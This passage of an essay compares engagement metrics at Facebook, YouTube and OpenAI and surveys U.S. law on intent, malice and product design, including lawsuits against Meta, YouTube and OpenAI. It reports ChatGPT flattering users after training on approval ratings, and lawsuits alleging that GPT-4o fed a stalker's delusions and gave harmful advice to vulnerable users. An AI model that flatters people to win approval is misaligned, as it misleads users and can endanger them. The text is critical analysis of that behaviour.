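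Facebook also had a less public reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." OpenAI reasons similarly when it treats people coming back daily as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

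Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and assigned points to each kind of interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz takes the weights for the first half of 2018 from an internal note dated 21 December 2017. They match the weights in the Journal except for replies to event invitations, which are worth 15 points in Metz's article and 30 in the Journal.

| Interaction | Points |
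|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the people knew each other, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

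Suppose a photo of a new puppy gets 200 likes and five long comments from friends, whose interactions count in full. At one point per like and 30 per long comment, it scores 200 + 150 = 350. A post that insults a group of people gets only 20 likes but 40 long, angry comments, so it scores 20 + 1,200 = 1,220. Even if all those likes and comments come from strangers, which cuts the score to 30%, the post gets 366 points and narrowly beats the puppy photo. The formula counts comments whether or not anyone enjoyed the conversation.

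Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how much feedback encouraged people to post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that the surveys did not seem to cover what people actually wrote in their posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had done a significant amount of research and run three tests before the launch.

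An employee asked early on whether the weight on reactions would produce "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation by Merrill and Oremus (2021), another warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible". These employees named both the weight and the effect they feared from it, which made their warnings much more specific than those at OpenAI about chatbots that keep people coming back.

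By the summer of 2018, many users had told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had a reason to dislike the change, but Facebook's researchers found similar problems. In a November memo, one reported that links with more negative comments drew more clicks, at BuzzFeed and at many of 13 other popular publishers and domains. A team of data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news.

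In April 2019, Facebook's researchers described how political parties had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". Politicians may prefer to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so these reports don't prove that the ranking caused the change. They do show that Facebook's researchers had a specific account of the problem about 15 months after the launch.

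### What Facebook's leaders accepted and refused

Employees proposed several remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others wanted to give less weight to the angry reaction, which appeared much more often on misinformation and abusive political posts. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had already cut all reactions from five points to four in 2018. They also report that at the last minute it dropped a later plan to give reactions different values, after which a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

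Researchers then focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted people would comment on or share as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this boost reduced false content. In spring 2020, Facebook made the change for posts about health and civic matters, and was making changes in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg in April 2020 to extend the change. According to the memo she wrote afterwards, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She quoted him as saying, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In an undated plan for a test covering all posts in at-risk countries, Facebook staff said they would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

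Nothing in Stepanov's account suggests that Zuckerberg wanted angry or false posts. He would apparently have accepted a remedy that did not noticeably lower MSI, so on Bratman's theory of intention he intended to protect the metric but did not intend the anger. But he knew what his staff had said about the metric's effects, and he limited how much MSI he would give up. A manager who does this cannot call the harm an accident, even if he regrets it.

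Facebook made corrections faster when the metric reduced its daily users. In April 2018 it noticed that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. It took two years from that April to remove the downstream boost even for civic and health posts. A fall in daily users is easier to measure than a rise in political anger, which explains part of the difference. But Bratman would also expect people to watch and protect what they aim at, as Facebook plainly did with daily use.

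Facebook lowered all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, and that autumn it reduced the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content. Users' activity did not fall, perhaps because angry reactions had added few points compared with likes. People clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each the angry clicks would have added up to about 3% of the points from likes.

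For years, some of Facebook's managers had resisted a change that turned out to involve no trade-off. The three conditions for adopting a by-product are that it is known, profitable and kept. The angry reaction seems not to have been profitable, though nobody could be sure of that until Facebook removed it. But managers' intentions depend more on what they believe about a trade-off than on whether it is real. If they keep outrage because they wrongly think it brings people back, they are still trying to profit from it.

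Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warns that leaked posts can mislead. It draws on a former member of Facebook's safety staff, who describes the company's habit of arguing in internal posts. An alarming memo may therefore record one employee's opinion. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which argued that ranking made people use Facebook more but made their friendships less meaningful. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Stepanov's memo is better evidence of the company's priorities because she was telling colleagues what the chief executive had decided.

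### YouTube's billion hours a day

YouTube adopted watch time as a metric to correct the side effects of an earlier one. Until 2012 it recommended videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. In March of that year it began to favor suggested videos that increased the total time people spent watching, and it later applied the same principle to search. In a post titled *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are "happier with the content they've found", and that more watching would also bring in more revenue. Views fell by 20% immediately, according to a later account by YouTube, which says the company accepted the drop to give viewers more value.

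YouTube then turned the measure into a business target of one billion hours a day. In 2012 people were watching about four billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, so the target required a more than sevenfold increase. YouTube reached it in October 2016. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, said the goal had given engineers a "North Star". When asked how his team chose what to optimize, Paul Covington, an engineer who worked on the recommendation system, said it was a product decision: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

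Engineers like Covington chose the method and the product division chose the metric, but nobody had to choose the videos. This is another case of Thompson's problem of many hands.

*YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation syndicated in the Daily Herald, draws on more than 20 current and recent employees and reports that staff objected to what the system promoted. Before he left Google in 2016, the engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The head of policy rejected the suggestion. Around early 2018, an employee grouped far-right videos into an imaginary category and found that it would have ranked with music, sports and gaming in engagement. A former executive said that lawyers had verbally advised staff outside the moderation team not to search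 for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken the company's legal position.

If that account is right, some of YouTube's ignorance was deliberate, and Thompson would not accept it as an excuse. But most of the sources are anonymous, and a YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She also said that extreme content generally did not do well there. In October 2017, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, rejected a plan by YouTube's leaders to reward engagement by paying video makers according to how much people watched, partly because he feared it would reinforce people's existing beliefs.

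In January 2019 YouTube announced a policy much like Zunger's. It would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false cures or claiming that the earth is flat, and it expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. By June, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by over 50%. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reports a 70% drop by the autumn, after more than 30 changes. This figure covers recommended videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

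If YouTube's figures are right, its recommendations had been bringing these videos much of their audience, and it could have reduced that audience earlier. The figures don't cover people who found the videos through a subscription or a link from another site. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* adds that borderline videos made up only a fraction of 1% of viewing in the United States. A share that small can still be a lot of viewing, since half of 1% of a billion hours a day would be five million hours.

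By then YouTube had also begun to measure satisfaction with surveys and likes. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports a problem with this, raised by the researcher Becca Lewis: viewers were satisfied with a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, and its latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube had moved from clicks to watch time and then toward satisfaction, each time to address a fault in the previous measure. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings also measure satisfaction, so OpenAI started with roughly the kind of measure YouTube had arrived at, and one fault of that measure was that it rewarded flattery.

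### Whether engagement ranking causes the harm

Even if Facebook's and YouTube's staff were right about their systems, the larger social harms may have had other causes. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence. That period began before Facebook's ranking change, and the clashes would have made people angrier.

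Outside researchers have stronger evidence that ranking changes what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's system chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The system amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the system chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger but may also have shown them more posts they agreed with, and a company that replaced engagement with stated preferences could see both effects.

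It is harder to show that the feed changes people's opinions. Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, tested this during the 2020 American election in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). For three months, some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram saw posts in chronological order. They used the sites much less and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook also saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political polarization did not change significantly. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, a bigger change than Stepanov had proposed. People then saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but again there was no significant effect on polarization.

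These results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes individuals more extreme, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of Facebook's 2018 change. The experiments began around the time Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, so they tested a milder system than the one its staff had complained about. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) also points out that Meta introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. And an experiment on individual users cannot undo what politicians and publishers have already learned about which posts succeed. For example, if Polish parties had become more negative, people with a chronological feed would still have seen negative posts.

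Research on YouTube has a similar limit. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with records of what people watched in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. People who did not subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them. This is good evidence against the popular idea that YouTube was leading ordinary viewers toward extremism in 2020. But the company had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study does not show whether the 2016 system did so.

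More recent experiments suggest that a feed's content can have modest effects on political attitudes. In 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of consenting users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. As they report in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), seeing fewer hostile political posts made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which people who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. If so, experiments that only switch ranking off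 will miss part of its effect. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

Overall, this research shows fairly well that engagement ranking can favor content people say they do not want. It has not shown that such ranking is a major cause of political polarization. The first finding matters more for deciding whether a metric's side effects are intended, because a company can foresee that a metric will favor unwelcome content without knowing how that content will affect society.

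### How use can rise while users are worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why users who dislike what a feed shows them might stay, and even use it more. In the paper's model, a person has an impulsive side, which takes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a reflective side, which compares the item with other things she could do with her time. The platform sees only what she does, so it can't tell which side decided.

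In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens a video app to watch something worth 6 to her reflective side. Any further video is worth only 1, and each video takes up time worth 2. She gains 4 from the first video and loses 1 on every video after that, so she should stop at one. But after each video, her impulsive side plays another with probability p, so she watches an average of p/(1 − p) extra videos.

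| Chance of another video (p) | Videos per visit, on average | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −5 |

If the company makes its videos more tempting and p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, she watches twice as much and gets a third as much benefit. She still opens the app every day, because a benefit of 1 is better than nothing. Her reflective side has a reason to stay away only when her net benefit falls below zero, which here happens once p passes 0.8.

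The company could also have doubled her viewing by improving its videos. If each extra video were worth 3 to her, she might happily choose to watch three of them and gain 7 from the visit. She would watch four videos, as before, so a manager who saw only the total could not know whether he had made her better or worse off.

OpenAI says it prefers daily return to time spent, and the example partly supports this. Daily return is the better metric because a user thinks about whether to open the app, but impulse may determine how long she stays. It reveals a problem, though, only when using the product has become worse for her than not using it, and only if she can stay away. In the example, two thirds of the benefit disappears before the return rate changes.

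The model fits a woman who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance and wishes she could stop. It fits other victims of flattery less well, because it assumes that people know what is good for them when they reflect. A man who believes the chatbot's false praise of his cafe has no regrets yet, and even on reflection he wants to return, because he has been misinformed. Surveys that ask people whether they spent their time well might detect the woman's problem, but they would probably miss his.

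### How closely ChatGPT resembles a feed

In all three cases, a company measured something easy to count in place of something it could not measure directly. Facebook counted comments to measure closeness between people, YouTube counted hours watched to measure enjoyment, and OpenAI used ratings and return visits to help measure usefulness. Each company had commercial reasons to want the number higher, and each had software learn what raised it. Employees at all three had doubts about the results that only later became public.

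The most obvious difference is that Facebook and YouTube rank what other people make, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. The BuzzFeed staff who felt pressed to make bad content, and the political parties that turned to insults, made their own choices and share the blame. OpenAI's rewards led to the flattery without any third party making such a choice. A chatbot can also write new praise for every user's novel, business or side of a quarrel, while a feed can show only what someone has posted.

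ChatGPT writes its own answers, so its developers can also test it more easily, and in this respect the comparison with social media understates OpenAI's responsibility. Facebook could not learn how Polish parties would respond to a ranking formula until it used the formula on a large scale, whereas OpenAI could have given the April candidate a thousand bad business plans in an afternoon and counted how many it praised.

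OpenAI, Facebook and YouTube all set some signals against others. Approval was only one of OpenAI's reward signals, and its defenders might cite the others as evidence that it wasn't trying only to maximize approval. Facebook said its ranking took account of more than 10,000 signals, and it lowered the scores of posts it judged harmful. YouTube lists clicks, viewing time, survey answers and a reduction for borderline videos among its signals. Having other signals therefore doesn't distinguish OpenAI from the other two companies, and what matters is whether the restraining signals were strong enough.

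Facebook's safeguards were sometimes too weak. Merrill and Oremus report that the system could cut a suspect post's score in half, which was enough to bury an ordinary post with a few hundred points. But a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. OpenAI's primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the April changes weakened its influence. In both cases, engineers had a safeguard but had not checked whether it was strong enough to offset the other signals they added.

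OpenAI's best defense is how quickly it acted. Facebook's researchers described the side effects of MSI in 2018, and the company was still expanding tests of a remedy for political posts in August 2021. YouTube took more than two years to adopt something like Zunger's proposal. OpenAI began to withdraw the April update four days after the rollout started. If keeping harmful systems for years is evidence of Facebook's and YouTube's priorities, critics should also give OpenAI credit for its speed.

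Part of the difference is that ChatGPT's users could see the flattery on their own screens and post it as a joke, whereas no Facebook user could see outrage spreading through everyone else's feed. OpenAI acted much more slowly on the milder sycophancy that remained in GPT-4o, so this part of its record looks more like Facebook's and YouTube's.

Users also react differently to outrage and flattery. Within months, users complained about the feed in Facebook's surveys, and its researchers found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like flattery. A chatbot company that copied the remedy of asking users if they were satisfied could therefore make its sycophancy worse, which is a good reason to give expert testers more authority than users when the two disagree.

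### What OpenAI could have known from the precedent

By the time OpenAI began to track daily use closely in early 2023, anyone in the industry could have known about this pattern. YouTube had explained publicly in 2012 that counting views encouraged misleading thumbnails. Nieman Lab mentions a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on divisive topics and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Bloomberg published its investigation of YouTube that year, and Haugen's documents added the internal history in 2021. The pattern was becoming visible from about 2018, and after 2021 a company that judged products by their users' behavior had no good excuse for not knowing this. The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube came too late to affect what OpenAI should have known in April 2025.

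A careful company that knew the history of feeds would have asked, before adding thumbs ratings to its rewards, what besides better answers would raise those ratings. The answer was flattery. Cotra and Anthropic had already identified that problem, which could not be learned from feeds alone, and OpenAI had its own rule against sycophancy. Given all this, OpenAI's failure to test for the problem looks more careless than it would in a company with no predecessors.

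The precedent also makes OpenAI reckless, but only if the people who approved the update had it in mind. Nobody can infer OpenAI's aims from Facebook's, and Zuckerberg's remark about a trade-off is evidence only of what he would give up to protect a metric. To show that someone at OpenAI made a similar choice, a critic would need an OpenAI document like Stepanov's memo, in which an employee proposes a way to reduce flattery, estimates how many users the company would lose and records the manager's answer.

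## How courts classify harm from product design

Although a critic would need a document like Stepanov's memo to prove that OpenAI's managers aimed at flattery, a plaintiff usually wouldn't need one to win a lawsuit over a chatbot. Much of the law on harmful products applies regardless of what the maker was aiming at. Where a company's state of mind does matter, legal terms such as "intent", "malice" and "willful" often have broader meanings than they do in everyday use.

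### Legal grades of fault

The moral grades of fault described earlier have close counterparts in law. For crimes, the standard American definitions are in section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the code in 1962 for state legislatures to use as a model. Most suits over products come under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The Institute summarizes tort law in its Restatements, which judges often follow but don't have to.

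| Legal category | What one must prove about the defendant's mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose (Model Penal Code) | Causing the result was the defendant's conscious object |
| Knowledge (Model Penal Code) | The defendant was aware that the result was practically certain |
| Recklessness (Model Penal Code) | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Negligence (Model Penal Code) | Nothing, but the defendant should have been aware of such a risk |
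| Intent (Restatement Third of Torts, § 1) | The defendant wanted the result or knew that it was substantially certain |
| Negligence (tort law) | Nothing, but the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would |
| Design defect | Nothing |
| Malice (California Civil Code § 3294) | The defendant intended injury, or willfully and consciously disregarded other people's rights or safety |

Under tort law, a result can count as intended even if the person did not want it. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair as a woman was about to sit on it. Washington's supreme court held that he could be liable for battery even if he did not want to hurt her, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. Tort law therefore matches Sidgwick's view of results that a person is sure of, but not his view of results that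 are merely probable.

A design can be defective even if its maker was careful and meant well. In California, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and then the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If a court applied the second test to a flattering chatbot, it would compare the flattery's benefits with its dangers and ask whether a less flattering model was feasible, regardless of why OpenAI had chosen the design.

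A California jury that finds malice, oppression or fraud can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, in addition to compensating the plaintiff. The plaintiff must prove one of the three by clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If she relies on the defendant's disregard for safety, she must also show that the conduct was "despicable". Against a corporation, she must trace the wrongdoing to an officer, a director or a managing agent (roughly, someone with real authority over company policy). The testers' Slack channel about HH would not be enough unless someone at that level knew of the danger.

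### Near certainty in a very large group

The definition of intent in tort is hard to apply to companies with many customers. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 100 million chance of seriously harming any given user. If it has 1,000 users, the chance that it harms anyone is one in 100,000. If it has 500 million users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, the company should expect about five serious injuries, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Under a literal reading of the Restatement, the large company intends to injure someone and the small one doesn't, even though they sell the same product and have taken the same care.

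A comment on the American Law Institute's definition of intent recommends limiting substantial certainty to cases in which the defendant knows that the harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. A railroad can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a developer can predict that some workers will get hurt building a skyscraper. According to the comment, neither causes those injuries intentionally.

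The legal scholar Kenneth Simons broadly defends this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). If the benefits of each train journey justify its small risk, running thousands of journeys is not a graver kind of wrong merely because the number of injuries becomes predictable. But this defense depends on the individual risks being justified. A railroad that skips brake inspections to save money can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which passengers it would injure.

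Courts are reluctant to treat statistical knowledge of harm as intent, but a company can owe punitive damages without intending harm. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, Ford argued that malice required an intention to harm a particular person. The California Court of Appeal held that consciously disregarding probable injury to others was enough. It upheld punitive damages on evidence that Ford's managers had known from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had put off inexpensive repairs. A company that knows its chatbot will harm some unknown fraction of its users could be liable on the same basis if it ignores the danger.

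A company may also receive warnings about a particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that GPT-4o fed his delusions, that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him and closed his account, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. She also alleges that she later warned OpenAI about him, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

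If she proves this, OpenAI had the specific kind of knowledge that the Restatement's comment describes, because it knew about one dangerous man and one likely victim. That would not show that OpenAI was substantially certain he would harm her, but it would be much stronger evidence of conscious disregard than a figure for the whole user base. Her case is hardly about choosing a metric, because she complains most about an employee's decision on one account.

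### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Some legal rules depend on the intention of whoever committed the harmful act. When a chatbot writes the harmful words, it is unclear whose intention matters. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability required an intention, companies might escape it by using AI programs to do what people would otherwise have done, since present programs don't have intentions as people do.

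One proposal is to judge AI programs by objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many situations. The law could require reasonable care from those who design and deploy a program, or hold them strictly liable for its harm. It could also presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Responsibility would then fall on the people and companies behind the program.

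The presumption would classify the April flattery as intended, because flattery was a foreseeable consequence of rewarding approval. But courts would be using that label to hold someone responsible, not to describe what anyone at OpenAI had in mind, so a critic could not cite it as evidence that the company wanted a flattering model. Requiring reasonable care is more straightforward, since courts could judge OpenAI's decisions about training and testing without claiming to know anyone's aims.

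Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

Some of the suits against OpenAI mix intention with carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes four early cases that use a California statute making it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The plaintiffs plead it through negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety law as evidence of carelessness. To win on this theory, they would presumably have to show that someone acted deliberately, even though the claim is for negligence. If nobody at OpenAI knew of the conversation, only ChatGPT could have acted deliberately, which is the difficulty Ayres and Balkin describe.

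### What the jury decided in K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to award damages over the design of social media platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial.

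Her case against Meta rested on negligence and negligent failure to warn, the claims Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed to proceed in her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2026). The jury never considered whether Instagram or YouTube was defectively designed in the strict sense, because the court had held that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, which come to this:

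1. Was Meta negligent in how it designed or operated Instagram?
2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
5. Did Meta fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have given one?
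7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to each question and also found YouTube liable on both claims. None of the questions was about addiction, or about whether either company meant to harm anyone or designed its features to be hard to resist. A juror who thought Meta had overlooked a danger it should have noticed could have answered yes to all seven.

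The jury went further in another *Verdict Form*, on damages, finding clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". It did not have to specify which. Under section 3294, malice can consist of conscious disregard for safety, so this finding does not establish that either company wanted to injure K.G.M. It does mean the jury thought both companies had done something worse than overlook a risk.

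Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve votes. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70% and YouTube 30%. After hearing further argument, the jurors took about 40 minutes to add $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions.

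The arguments resembled those about OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta does not design its platforms to maximize time spent on them and focuses on giving users value. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded jurors of YouTube's target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Meta's lawyer pointed to evidence that the company was not trying to hurt its users. That evidence addresses malice in the form of intent to harm, but another form, conscious disregard for people's safety, is possible even when a company sincerely hopes that nobody gets hurt.

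Several accounts of the verdict claim more than the jury found. Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* says that the jury held the companies liable for "deliberately designing addictive social media platforms". It also lists malice, oppression "and" fraud, where the verdict form has "or". Daily Journal writes that jurors had to decide whether the companies "knowingly engineered" their features to foster addictive use, but the verdict forms record no answer to that question. Fortune (2026) explains malice as "highly egregious conduct", which describes how bad the conduct must be but not the defendant's state of mind.

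Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, writes that the jury found the companies "knew" their design choices were probably dangerous. The question about warnings doesn't establish this, because it also covers what the companies should have known. But the firm may still be close to the truth, because if the jury based its finding of malice on conscious disregard, it must have believed the companies were aware of the danger.

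On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive award. Lanier's firm says she cited evidence of willful and conscious disregard for the safety of minors when she upheld the award. If so, she upheld it based on the form of malice that doesn't require anyone to have wanted the injury.

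Kuhl also rejected defenses based on the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Either defense could have ended the case even if the companies were at fault. An article on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' commentary, quotes her finding that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on the platform".

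Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and a Google spokesman said YouTube also planned to appeal. A higher court could still overturn the verdict on grounds unrelated to what the companies knew or wanted.

### How the complaints against OpenAI describe sycophancy

The main group of private suits against OpenAI is in San Francisco County Superior Court. In *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve cases under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported the petition, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. Murphy paused all the cases until a judge took charge of the group, and he did not consider whether OpenAI was at fault.

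The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for the order in November 2025. Their petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that fostered psychological dependence, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a persistent effort to keep conversations going. It calls the humanlike design choices "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

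"Design" is ambiguous in these complaints. When lawyers say that a wobbly chair has a design defect, they mean that it wobbles because of how it was designed, not that anyone wanted it to wobble. A claim that sycophancy was part of ChatGPT's design may therefore mean only that OpenAI's choices produced it, which the company has more or less admitted about the April update. The claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in order to flatter people is much stronger.

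Some plaintiffs do make the stronger claim. The woman suing over her stalker alleges that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no". According to Fortune (2025), the first suits by the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If senior people saw such warnings, that would support a finding of conscious disregard, but it would not by itself show that anyone released the model because it was sycophantic.

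The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and unfair competition. That October, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm. Time reported that their lawyers described the amendment as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Someone can loosen a rule on purpose without intending the harm that follows, so proving this allegation may show only that OpenAI intended the rule change. To claim punitive damages in California, however, the Raines need to show only conscious disregard.

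Another family cites the Model Spec in its lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of their adult daughter, who had epilepsy. They say GPT-4o gave her dangerous medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI's rules forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text even if a user asks for it, but treat the limits on medical advice as less binding. The family concludes that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail" and chose not to. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

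The same argument could apply to sycophancy, since users could also override the rule against it. OpenAI's defenders can cite the rule to show that the company did not want a flattering model, but plaintiffs could also use it as evidence that OpenAI recognized the danger and could have guarded against it more firmly.

State governments rely on different laws. Florida's June 2026 complaint allows the court to find OpenAI's conduct either reckless or willful. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued on 14 October share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states describe a "reckless pursuit of profit", according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). But Geo News reports that their legal claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, a condition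 that endangers the public.

A deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the states allege that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They could prove this without showing that anyone wanted the model to flatter users. Arizona, one of the eight states, can seek civil penalties for willful violations of its consumer fraud law, but the statute counts a violation as willful even if the defendant only should have known that its conduct was of the kind the law prohibits.

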